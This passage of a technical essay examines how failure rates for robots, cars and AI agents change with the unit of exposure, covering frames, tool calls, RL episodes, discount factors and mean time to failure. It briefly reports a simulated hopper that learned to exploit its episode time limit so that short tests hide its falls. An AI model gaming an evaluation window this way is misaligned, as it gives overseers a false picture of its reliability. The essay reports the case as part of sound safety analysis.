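| Share of the risk allowed to perception | 1/2 to 1/10 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^16 | Ad hoc |

Gottschalk and colleagues deal with correlation between frames by spacing them out. A camera that takes 30 frames per second in a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour takes one every 46 centimetres. They judge that frames less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. Measuring the gap in metres also makes the calculation independent of the car's speed.

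The confidence multiplier comes from the 3/n rule and its stricter versions. The extra safety reflects a guess that people will expect robots to be 10 to 100 times safer than themselves. The last step divides by perception's share of the acceptable risk, because failures in other parts of the car can also kill people.

Only the 250 million kilometres come from data. The high result is about 15,000 times the low one. The ad hoc choices account for a factor of 5,000, and the choice of confidence level accounts for the remaining factor of about three.

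Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling the low number of frames would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019, and conclude that direct testing is largely infeasible. This conclusion depends partly on the ad hoc choices. Without the last two steps, the low number drops to 7.5 × 10^10 frames, which would cost about 58 billion euros to label. That is still a huge sum for a test that would only show that the car is about as safe as a human driver.

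The spacing affects the cost of labelling, but not the distance the car must drive. At the low end, 1.5 × 10^12 frames at ten-metre intervals cover 15 billion kilometres. Labelling a frame every metre would require ten times as many frames over the same distance. Ten metres may also be too short a gap, since rain or low sun can impair a camera for many kilometres. The delivery robot covers ten metres in 4.5 seconds and makes 45 decisions in that time, often about the same person.

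### Finer slices of the same test

If the robot has driven for 1,000 hours without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on its catastrophe rate of 3/1,000, or 0.003 per hour. The same test contains 36 million decisions, so the bound per decision is 3/36,000,000, or about 8 × 10^-8. Multiplying this by 36,000 decisions per hour gives 0.003 per hour again.

The per-decision and hourly bounds agree at any control frequency. With K decisions per hour and T hours of testing, the bound per decision is 3/(KT), and multiplying by K gives the hourly bound, 3/T. A developer who advertises 36 million decisions without a catastrophe is describing the same 1,000 hours. At 100 decisions per second, those hours would contain 360 million decisions, but the hourly bound would still be 3,000 times the robot's assumed rate of 10^-6. Lowering the bound takes more hours of driving, preferably in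 places the robot has not already covered.

### Opportunities for a catastrophe

Most of the robot's decisions cannot hurt anyone, because nobody is nearby. Suppose, as before, that one person an hour steps in front of it and that each encounter lasts two seconds. Then only 20 of the hour's 36,000 decisions matter. If all catastrophes happen in these encounters, the rate among the relevant decisions is 10^-6/20 = 5 × 10^-8, or 1,800 times the rate over all decisions. It is simpler to count each encounter once, like a demand on a safety function. The hourly catastrophe rate is then the number of opportunities per hour (situations in which a wrong action could cause a catastrophe) multiplied by the failure probability per opportunity. Neither factor includes the control frequency, although that frequency may affect how well the robot handles an encounter.

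In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) similarly estimate a collision rate by multiplying the hourly rate of serious missed detections by the probability that the car is in a situation where a miss would cause a collision. From drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate that cars spend 19.9% of their time in such situations, for example close behind a slower vehicle.

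To obtain a miss rate, Oboril and colleagues ran a detector on 1.4 hours of recordings from a different dataset, at five frames per second. The detector made three serious misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Dividing 17 by 1.4 hours gives 12.1 missed frames per hour (the paper prints this as 12.1 per second). Multiplying that by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions per hour, or one every 0.4 hours. They stress that they used an academic detector for illustration and expect a real car with several sensors to perform much better.

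Counting frames can also distort an hourly rate, as this calculation shows. If the recordings had contained ten frames per second, the same three misses would have filled about 34 frames, and the predicted collision rate would have doubled. Counting three misses instead of 17 frames gives 2.1 misses and 0.43 collisions per hour, or one collision every 2.3 hours. This collision rate may be somewhat too low, because a miss that lasts a second is more likely than a momentary one to overlap with a dangerous situation. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every frame as a new situation and plan to include the duration of errors in later work.

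Their product is also correct only if misses and dangerous situations are independent. If heavy rain both blinds the detector and makes the cars ahead brake, the true collision rate is higher than the product. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) deal with this by making each factor conditional on the one before it: how often a hazardous scenario occurs, how often a harmful sequence of perception errors occurs within it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. In one example, a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle over several frames. For the robot, the factors might be one encounter per hour, a probability of 10^-5 that it overlooks the person for long enough to hit them, and a probability of 0.1 that the collision kills or seriously injures them. These multiply to 10^-6 per hour.

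Gottschalk and colleagues object to leaving out frames that look harmless, because cars on autopilot have had fatal accidents in situations that a human would not have considered critical. They refuse to discount any frames without proof that hazardous ones can be distinguished from harmless ones. This is a strong objection to using opportunities to shrink a test, but a weaker one to using the product to estimate risk, provided that the analyst adds a separate rate for catastrophes outside the listed situations. Estimating that rate still requires ordinary driving, including the uneventful parts.

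### Tokens, tool calls, turns and tasks

An agent that runs on a language model has no fixed control frequency. It produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Some of that text forms tool calls, such as commands to run a program or send an email. A turn usually means everything the agent does from a user's message until it next stops, and a task may take many turns.

In recent logs of coding agents, these units differ greatly in size. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls per session. Its developers may not be typical, since they were early adopters who chose to publish their logs, but *TraceLab* (2026) reports similar averages of more than nine requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request.

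Suppose that an agent does something catastrophic in one of every 10,000 sessions. With the averages from SWE-chat and an assumed 500 tokens per tool call, the rates are:

| Exposure unit | Units per session | Catastrophe rate per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | 10^-4 |
| User prompt and the turn that follows | 12.7 | 7.9 × 10^-6 |
| Tool call | 111 | 9.0 × 10^-7 |
| Token | 55,600 | 1.8 × 10^-9 |

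The token is the least useful of these units. Most tokens have no effect outside the conversation, and a model that writes longer explanations before acting would have a lower failure rate per token even if it took the same actions.

Tool calls are closer to actions in the world, but their number depends on the software around the model. If a developer lets an agent combine three commands in one call, the failure rate per call can triple with no change in what the agent does. Agents also make some calls in parallel, and calls from the same output are hardly separate decisions.

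Turns vary widely in length. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, so the longest turns last at least 60 times as long as a typical one. Converting to hours only partly solves this problem, because the same model can run at different speeds. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times faster. If the agent behaved identically in that mode, its failure rate per hour of generation would also rise by a factor of 2.5.

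The word "turn" also has more than one meaning. *Codified Context* (2026) counts 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns" in 283 sessions, or about six turns per prompt. Anthropic would count roughly one turn per prompt, so the same failures could give rates per turn that differ by a factor of about six.

The available records often determine the unit. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests to its public API into sessions, so it analysed a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls. A provider in that position can estimate a failure rate per call, but not per session or task. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

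These calls give a rough count of opportunities. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share also held for SWE-chat, a session would contain about 0.9 irreversible calls. One catastrophe per 10,000 sessions would then be 1.1 × 10^-4 per irreversible call, over 100 times the rate per tool call. The 0.8% is uncertain because Claude classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from simulations. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look reversible, such as finding a password in one call and using it in another.

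A rate per task is the easiest for a user to interpret, but tasks vary even more than turns do. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding benchmark, a trial took about seven user messages on average, while one of the longest took 27 messages and more than 1,000 agent steps. A failure rate per task therefore needs a description of the tasks, just as a rate per decision needs the control frequency.

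## Rates per episode in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring more reward. Researchers usually divide training into episodes with a maximum number of steps, and reset the agent and its surroundings after each one. Many limits on failure in this field are therefore set per episode, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how long an episode lasts.

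### Three ways to write a limit

The standard framework for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for undesirable states or actions and a limit on that cost. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can without exceeding the limit.

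Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write the limit. Three of them use different units. In the table, an episode has T + 1 steps, numbered from 0 to T, c_t is the cost at step t, and ξ is the limit:

| What the limit applies to | Condition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + … + c_T] ≤ ξ | Cost per episode |
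| Chance of any unsafe state | P(at least one unsafe state) ≤ ξ | Probability per episode |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t for every t | Cost per step |

If an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other state has a cost of 0, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. A limit on the expected total cost therefore limits a failure rate, not a probability.

A limit on every step is stricter than the same limit on the average across steps. Suppose an agent is perfectly safe for 999 steps and then has a 1% probability of entering an unsafe state on the last. The average probability is only 10^-5 per step, but the agent breaks any limit below 1% on the final step.

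According to Wachi and colleagues, the expected total cost is among the most popular forms because it has the same structure as the total reward and suits the same algorithms. The chance of reaching any unsafe state is hard to optimise directly, so most researchers approximate it, commonly with the expected number of unsafe steps.

To see why this works, let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as Boole's inequality. Hence

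P(N ≥ 1) ≤ P(step 0 is unsafe) + … + P(step T is unsafe) = E[N].

The equality holds because each step adds 1 to N if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds its probability of being unsafe. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 therefore also keeps the chance of any unsafe step below 1%.

The inequality can be very loose, though. The exact relationship is

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × m,

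where m is the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have at least one. Suppose the delivery robot rolls off the kerb on one trip in 100 and takes a minute to get back onto the pavement. At ten decisions per second, it spends 600 steps on the road. The chance of an unsafe state is 1% per trip, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 6. If the operator wanted a 1% chance and enforced it by limiting the expected number to 0.01, the robot would fail the test by a factor of 600. To pass, it could leave the pavement on only one trip in 60,000.

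Doubling the control frequency would double the expected number of unsafe steps but leave the chance of rolling off the pavement at 1%. The two figures are equal only if the first unsafe state ends the episode, because N then cannot exceed one.

Limiting the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step can mislead in the other direction. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, note that some earlier work called an agent safe if it had a high probability of being in a safe state at each step. Suppose that probability is 99% and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Then 99% of episodes are entirely safe if the other 1% are unsafe from start to finish, but only about one in 23,000 is entirely safe if unsafe steps occur independently. Paternain and colleagues therefore require the agent to stay safe for the whole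 episode with a stated probability.

### Dividing an episode limit among the steps

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to turn a limit on the whole episode into a cost per step. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of any unsafe state. They charge the agent 1 − δ/(T+1) for each unsafe step and credit it with δ/(T+1) for each safe one. Over an episode with N unsafe steps, this adds up to

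N × (1 − δ/(T+1)) − (T + 1 − N) × δ/(T+1) = N − δ.

If the expected total is zero or less, then E[N] ≤ δ, and by Boole's inequality the chance of any unsafe state is also at most δ. The unsafe share of all steps must therefore average at most δ/(T+1). Paternain and colleagues proved the same result earlier, in terms of the average probability of being safe.

With δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, the average limit is 10^-5 per step. This limit is valid only for 1,000-step episodes. Over 10,000 steps, a rate of 10^-5 gives 0.1 expected unsafe steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe step is 1 − (1 − 10^-5)^10,000, or 9.5%. To keep that chance at 1%, the developer would have to lower the limit to 10^-6 per step.

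The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an algorithm that enforces it can rule out a robot that meets the limit. The robot that rolls off the kerb on 1% of its trips meets a 1% limit exactly. A trip has 18,000 steps, so the condition allows an average of 5.6 × 10^-7 unsafe steps per step, but the robot averages 3.3 × 10^-4.

The condition may even rule out every available policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions). To show that a solution exists, Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy completes an episode safely with probability at least 1 − δ/(T+1). For δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, this policy can fail in at most about one episode in 100,000. So a developer who would accept one failure in 100 episodes can be sure that a solution exists only if some policy is about a thousand times safer than that.

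Mestres and colleagues tried their method on two kinds of robot:

| Robot | Decisions per second | Episode | Steps | Limit per episode | Average limit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 50 | 10 s | 500 | 10% | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Crazyflie drone | 100 | 10 s | 1,000 | 5% | 5 × 10^-5 |

An hour contains 360 ten-second episodes, so these limits allow up to 36 episodes with a violation per hour for the humanoid and 18 for the drone. These rates would be far too high for catastrophes, but a violation here is milder than a crash. The walking humanoid commits a violation if its trunk drops below 0.67 metres above the ground or it leans too far, and the drone does so if it comes within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of its arena.

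The first attempts constrained the probability directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because a signal that only records whether a whole episode was safe is too sparse. Later training therefore used the cost per step. In simulation, the humanoid broke the walking constraints in substantially fewer episodes than under a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and earned similar rewards. In the squatting task, PPO did about as well once it had a suitable penalty for unsafe states, though the right size of penalty varied greatly from task to task.

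Policies trained in simulation also worked on the physical robots without further training. The humanoid crawled and squatted within its height limits, and the drone dodged approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues do not report the number of hardware runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with the 10% and 5% limits.

The theory does not guarantee those limits in practice either. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of its assumptions and that its guarantees are loose. They also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives later steps less weight. At that value, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the humanoid's failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The evidence for the method is the low violation rate in simulation.

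### Episode length as a design choice

The number of steps in an episode is often a simulator setting rather than a property of the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of time limit. Some are part of the task, because the agent has only that long to act. Others exist only for training, since frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations. Pardo and colleagues tested 19 simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, of which 18 had a limit of 1,000 steps and one had a limit of 50.

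The DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used collection, sets no time limit on its tasks, so an experimenter has to pick one. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) limits each episode with the suite's humanoid to 25 seconds. The time between decisions in that experiment varies from 10 to 40 milliseconds, and an episode contains between 800 and 1,000 decisions.

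Here is what a failure rate of 1% per episode would mean for several of these robots, if nearly all episodes run to their full length:

| Robot | Steps per episode | Duration | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym hopper | 1,000 | about 7 s | about 5 |
| Crazyflie drone | 1,000 | 10 s | 3.6 |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 500 | 10 s | 3.6 |
| Control Suite humanoid | up to 1,000 | 25 s | 1.4 |
| Delivery robot, one trip | 18,000 | 30 min | 0.02 |

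Pardo and colleagues state that a million steps of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, take two hours, so a thousand steps take about 7 seconds. In other tasks, a thousand steps can last 10 or 25 seconds. The same 1% failure rate per episode corresponds to hourly rates that differ by a factor of about 250.

An agent can also learn to exploit the time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopper to travel as far as possible in a fixed time and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". With a limit of 300 steps, or about two seconds, the hopper is not penalized for this, but it would generally fall if the simulation continued. A tester who stopped at step 300 might record few or no falls, while one who let the same hopper run to step 600 would record a fall in most episodes.

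For tasks that should continue indefinitely, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends that when an episode stops only because time has run out, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing. A hopper trained this way, in episodes of only 200 steps, hopped for at least a million steps. The length of the training episodes therefore does not have to limit how long an agent can run safely, provided that the algorithm does not treat the time limit as the end of the task.

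A time limit can change the risks an agent takes long before the last step. In another of their simulations, a car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can wait its turn, which moves it up one slot with probability 50% and never causes a crash, or try to overtake, which moves it up with probability 80% and causes a crash with probability 10%. A car that always overtakes has a one-in-nine chance of crashing before each advance, so given enough time it crashes in 1 − (8/9)^9, or 65%, of episodes. With plenty of time, a car can reach the exit safely by waiting. The trained agent took the remaining time into account and overtook when it needed to. A tighter limit would therefore, up to a point, cause more crashes per episode, even if the queue and the odds of each action stayed the same.

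### A humanoid that seldom fell

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents, which had a median rate of about one fall in 110,000 episodes. The agents' rates ranged from one fall in 60,000 episodes to one in 180,000. For each agent, they used the version from training that was most reliable according to their method, since the final version was often not the safest.

Their appendix gives a maximum of 1,000 steps per episode but no duration in seconds. The humanoid comes from the Control Suite, so 25 seconds per episode is a reasonable assumption. 110,000 episodes then last 2.75 million seconds, or 764 hours, and the median rate is about 1.3 × 10^-3 falls per hour, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 × 10^-3 over the five agents. A robot that stood for eight hours a day would fall about every three months at the median rate. The delivery robot's assumed rate of catastrophes is about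 1,300 times lower, although a fall in a simulator is not a catastrophe in the same sense.

Uesato and colleagues report that random testing needs 77 hours on average to find a fall. These are hours of computer time, so the resulting figure of 0.013 falls per hour is not the rate for a robot moving in real time. On the 25-second assumption, the simulator ran about ten times faster than a real robot would move.

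The conversion to hours also assumes a constant hazard, and there is reason to doubt this because the risk of a fall evidently depends heavily on the starting pose. Each episode began in a standing pose drawn at random from a large collection. When Uesato and colleagues instead chose poses that a neural network predicted to be risky, they could find a fall in a median of 33 episodes rather than 110,000.

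An hour of testing in 25-second episodes includes 144 starting poses, compared with one in an hour of uninterrupted standing. If most falls come from an awkward start, a humanoid left standing would fall much less often than once in 764 hours. If instead it slowly drifts off balance over several minutes, it might fall much more often, and the short episodes would not reveal the problem. An operator who wants the rate for long periods of standing therefore has to run tests that long.

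The figure of about 300,000 training episodes is also a conversion. Uesato and colleagues counted 250 to 300 million training steps and divided by the maximum of 1,000 steps per episode, which gives roughly 275,000 episodes. But a fall ended an episode early, and the agents fell very often at the start of training, so the true number of episodes must have been higher, perhaps by a lot.

### Episodes of unequal length

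When episodes vary in length, an analyst can average the failures in several ways, and the results may differ widely. Suppose an agent completes 900 episodes of one minute without a failure, and 100 episodes of 100 minutes, ten of which contain one failure each. The total time is 900 + 10,000 = 10,900 minutes, or 181.7 hours, so the failure rate is 0.055 per hour.

Suppose the analyst calculates an hourly rate for each episode and averages the 1,000 results. The 10 episodes with one failure in a hundred minutes each have a rate of 0.6 per hour, and the other 990 have a rate of zero. The average is 10 × 0.6/1,000 = 0.006 per hour, about nine times lower.

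The discrepancy arises because the average of rates gives every episode the same weight. The one-minute episodes make up 90% of the episodes but only 8% of the time. If the agent ran for another 1,000 hours with the same mix of episodes, the expected number of failures would be 55, not 6. Weighting each episode's rate by its share of the total time gives the correct rate, which equals total failures divided by total time.

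For a constant hazard rate h, the number of failures divided by the total time is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of h that makes the observed record most probable. If each failure ends its episode, an episode that fails at time t contributes a factor of h × exp(−ht) to the likelihood, and one that ends at time t without failure contributes exp(−ht). For k failures in a total time L, the product is h^k × exp(−hL), which is largest when h = k/L, however the time is divided into episodes.

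The failure rate in this example is 1% per episode. Dividing it by the mean episode length, 10.9 minutes, gives the correct hourly rate: 0.01/(10.9/60) = 0.055 failures per hour. The median length is one minute, and using it would give 0.6 failures per hour, about eleven times the correct rate. The 1% rate is also a poor forecast for any particular episode, since one in ten of the long episodes failed.

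None of the short episodes failed, but they could still have the same failure rate per hour as the long episodes, because they lasted only 15 hours in total. At the long episodes' rate of 0.06 failures per hour, the expected number of failures in 15 hours is 0.9, and the chance of seeing none is 41%.

Averaging the rates of single episodes can also produce a result that is much too high. If one of the ten failures had ended its episode after six seconds, that episode's rate would be one failure in six seconds, or 600 per hour, and the average over all 1,000 episodes would rise from 0.006 to 0.6 per hour. Total failures divided by total time would rise only from 0.0550 to 0.0556 per hour.

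## Agents that have no natural episode

Dividing failures by total time works for an agent that never stops, but a probability of failure must be defined over a period with a beginning and an end. For the delivery robot, that period can be a trip. A robot that patrols a warehouse day and night, or a software agent that watches an inbox, has no obvious point at which one attempt ends and the next begins.

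### Certain failure over unlimited time

Suppose an agent's hazard at every step is at least some positive number c. It survives each step with probability at most 1 − c, and n steps with probability at most (1 − c)^n. This bound approaches zero as n grows, however small c is, so an agent that runs forever is certain to fail. The steps don't have to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on having survived so far.

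The delivery robot drives five hours a day, or 1,825 hours a year. At a rate of 10^-6 catastrophes per hour, it has a 0.18% chance of a catastrophe in one year, 1.8% in ten years and 84% in a thousand. Over unlimited time the probability is 1, even if the rate is a thousand times lower. A "1% probability of catastrophe" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated time horizon.

Failure is not certain if the hazard falls fast enough. In continuous time, the probability of survival is exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole run. If the robot's hazard starts at 10^-6 per hour and halves after every 1,000 hours, H is 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + …, which never exceeds 0.002, so the robot has a 0.2% chance of ever causing a catastrophe.

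Failure can still be certain even if the hazard falls towards zero. If the hazard is 10^-6/n per hour in the nth block of 1,000 hours, H is 0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain. But H only reaches 1 after about 10^434 blocks. In the first 100,000 hours, or 55 years, this robot has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe, compared with 0.2% for the one whose hazard halves. No test of realistic length could show whether a hazard will add up to a finite total, so this exception is of little use to an operator.

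### States that an agent never leaves

An agent can also avoid eventual failure by reaching states from which it cannot fail. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) show in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that this is the only way under certain conditions. Their system moves in discrete steps, and its next state is a fixed, continuous function of its current state and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution over a closed and bounded set, and the safe states also form a closed and bounded set.

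Under these conditions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state unless the safe states include an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system, once inside, stays in forever with probability 1. If there is such a set, a system that starts in it stays safe forever with probability 1. Wu and colleagues credit an earlier, more general version of this result to Tkachev and Abate (2014).

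The proof starts with the states that have the highest probability of staying safe forever. Call that probability m, and suppose it is positive. The probability at any safe state is the average of the probabilities at its possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. None of these can exceed m, so the average at a best state can equal m only if practically every next state also has probability m. The system therefore moves from one best state to another and never fails.

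A guarantee that holds with probability 1 can still fail for sequences of disturbances that have probability zero. To exclude those failures, Wu and colleagues also require that disturbances close to any value in the permitted set have a positive probability. The system then has an invariant set that no permitted sequence of disturbances can push it out of.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, a point moves inside a disc of radius 1. Each step halves its distance from the centre and adds a random disturbance that is stronger further out. In an inner disc with a tenth of the area, no permitted disturbance can move the point outwards. When the point starts 0.45 from the centre, outside the inner disc, Wu and colleagues certify with 99.9% confidence that it has at least a 94% probability of staying safe forever. It can leave the safe region only before it reaches the inner disc. An older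 method guarantees only a 97% probability of staying safe at each step, so its lower bound falls to 5% after 100 steps.

The result depends on the safe states being bounded. A gambler who starts with ten units, and on each bet wins one unit with probability 60% or loses one with probability 40%, goes bankrupt with probability (0.4/0.6)^10, or 1.7%, and otherwise plays forever. Bankruptcy is possible from any sum of money, but the gambler usually survives because the money tends to grow without limit, so the hazard falls fast enough to have a finite total. If the casino confiscated everything above 100 units, bankruptcy would be certain.

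A delivery robot on a pavement has no set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely, as long as someone can step in front of it wherever it is. A robot switched off in its depot is in such a set, called an invariant set, but it can't make deliveries. For most useful agents, the practical question is therefore how long they are likely to run before they fail.

### Walking robots and the leak rate

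In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) answer that question for simple walking machines on uneven ground. They use a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

A small invented chain shows how the method works. At each step a robot is steady, stumbling or fallen:

| Current state | Steady next | Stumbling next | Fallen next |
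|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Stumbling | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Fallen | 0% | 0% | 100% |

"Fallen" is an absorbing state, because the robot cannot leave it. A steady robot cannot fall on the next step, while a stumbling one falls with probability 1%, so the hazard at first depends on the starting state. After about ten steps, the starting state hardly matters. About 1.9% of the robots still upright are then stumbling, and 1% of those fall on the next step, so the hazard settles at 0.019% per step. The mean time to failure is 5,200 steps from a steady start and 5,100 from a stumbling one.

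The eigenvalues of this table of probabilities give the same answer more directly. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one component of the initial mix of states changes at every step. Here they are 1, 0.99981 and 0.48:

- The eigenvalue of 1 belongs to the fallen state, which is permanent.
- The eigenvalue of 0.99981 is the share of upright robots that remain upright after another step, once the start no longer matters.
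- The eigenvalue of 0.48 governs the influence of the start, which roughly halves at each step.

The hazard settles at 1 − λ₂ per step, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. Byl and Tedrake call 1 − λ₂ the "leakage rate" in their slides *Stability of passive dynamic walking on uneven terrain*. The mean time to failure is 1/(1 − λ₂), which for the invented robot is again about 5,200 steps.

One machine in *Metastable Walking Machines* is a rimless wheel that rolls downhill on eight spokes. The slope between one spoke's contact and the next is random, with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5. Byl and Tedrake divided the wheel's speed into 250 values and calculated the next speed for each of them on 601 possible slopes. They treated a wheel too slow to complete another step as permanently stopped (the absorbing state). The resulting transition matrix had a second eigenvalue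 of 0.999998446 and a third of about 0.5. The starting speed therefore has little effect after a few steps, and the wheel then stops with probability 1.6 × 10^-6 per step, or about once in 640,000 steps. Most failures came suddenly from ordinary speeds, so the wheel's speed would give little warning.

The mean time to failure can distinguish machines that perform alike in a test without noise. Byl and Tedrake compared two versions of a two-legged walker with different leg proportions. Either can walk forever down an even slope from a suitable start. When the slope varied with a standard deviation of half a degree, one lasted about 180,000 steps on average and the other about 20. They also point out that the same calculation gives a mean in seconds or metres if each step is weighted by its duration or length.

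*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) applied the method to a simulated two-legged robot with a learned controller. The mean time to failure was 32 steps when a brief push hit the robot in 60% of its gait cycles, and 117 steps when pushes came in 20% of cycles. If a step is a full gait cycle, that is one fall per 19 pushes in the first test and one per 23 in the second, so a rate per push would have carried over from one test to the other much better than a rate per step. The word "step" is ambiguous because the chain advances by a full gait cycle, which contains two footsteps, so 32 steps may mean 32 footsteps or 64.

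The single leak rate is valid only if the agent's state stops depending on where it started long before the agent is likely to fail, which requires 1 − |λ₂| to be much smaller than 1 − |λ₃|. Byl and Tedrake describe a case that breaks this condition, a walker on terrain that repeats every seven metres. Several eigenvalues then lie just below 1 in magnitude, and the state of the surviving walkers keeps changing in a cycle. Slow changes in the agent can cause a similar problem. If a robot's camera gets dirtier over months, the robot's state still depends on its starting state after ten million steps.

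The calculation also has practical limits. Byl and Tedrake's software could not resolve mean times above about 10^14 steps, because λ₂ was then too close to 1. The delivery robot's assumed mean of 3.6 × 10^10 decisions is below that limit, but the calculation would work only if the table included the rare events that cause the robot's catastrophes. Byl and Tedrake also say that a fine grid of states does not scale to complicated machines. Talele and Byl needed 28,757 states for their robot even with only four kinds of push. Nobody could write such a table for an agent whose state includes thousands of words of text and the contents of a computer. The mean can instead be estimated from observed runs, but for rare failures the 3/n rule would again require a very large number of them.

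### Discounting as a hidden episode

For tasks without an end, reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that the total stays finite.

A limit on discounted failures implies an average episode length of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) defines safety as a weighted average of the probabilities of staying safe over every possible horizon, with weight (1 − γ)γ^h for a horizon of h steps. These weights are the probabilities of a random stopping time, where a run continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops. The limit therefore applies to the chance that the agent fails before the run stops. Unsafe states are absorbing in this paper, so each run can fail only once.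 Paternain and colleagues describe the same equivalence between discounting and random stopping for rewards.

To find the hazard that such a limit permits, let q be a constant probability of failure per step and F the probability of failing before the run stops. The agent either fails on the current step or survives it, continues with probability γ, and faces the same situation again. Hence

F = q + (1 − q)γF, which gives F = q/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

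Setting F equal to the limit δ and solving for q gives

q = δ(1 − γ)/(1 − δγ).

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% limit, the permitted failure probability q is 1.01 × 10^-4 per step, or one failure in 9,901 steps. At ten decisions per second, that is one failure every 16.5 minutes, so a developer could report a 1% limit on failure for a robot that fails 3.6 times an hour. Wagener and colleagues include a horizon of zero steps, which reduces the mean horizon from 100 steps to 99 and the permitted interval to 16.3 minutes.

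The permitted rate depends heavily on γ:

| Discount factor | Mean run before stopping | Average time between failures under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 1.7 minutes |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 16.5 minutes |
| 0.999 | 1.7 minutes | 2.75 hours |
| 0.9999 | 17 minutes | 27.5 hours |

The horizon in seconds set by a discount factor γ depends on the control frequency. At 20 decisions per second, a γ of 0.99 gives a mean run of five seconds and permits a failure every 8.3 minutes. An engineer who doubles the frequency has to replace γ with its square root to keep the same horizon in seconds.

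An agent that is certain to fail can still meet a discounted limit. Suppose a robot drives perfectly for 46 seconds and then always crashes. At 10 steps per second, it crashes at step 460. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the run ends at each step, so the chance that a run lasts long enough to include the crash is 0.99^460, or 0.0098. The robot therefore meets the 1% limit.

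Paternain and colleagues show that the probability of failure up to a chosen step T is at most δ if the discounted sum of the probabilities of being unsafe is at most δγ^T. Every step up to T has a weight of at least γ^T, so the undiscounted sum up to T is at most δ. For a delivery trip of 18,000 steps, a 1% limit and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum would have to stay below 10^-80, which is too small to check. If γ were set to give a mean run of 18,000 steps, the limit would be about 0.0037. Anyone using a discounted limit for safety should therefore choose γ to match the period that matters, and state that period in seconds or hours.

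### Substitutes for an episode

Without an episode, an operator can report a hazard rate, a mean time to failure, or a probability over some chosen period. Here are the options for the delivery robot:

| Measure | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 10^-6 per hour | How long the robot will be in use |
| Mean time to failure | 10^6 hours, or 548 years of use | How failures are spread around the mean |
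| Chance of failure in a three-year service life | 0.55% | When in those years the risk is highest, and any use beyond them |
| Chance of failure between weekly resets | 3.5 × 10^-5 | The number of weeks, and damage that a reset does not repair |

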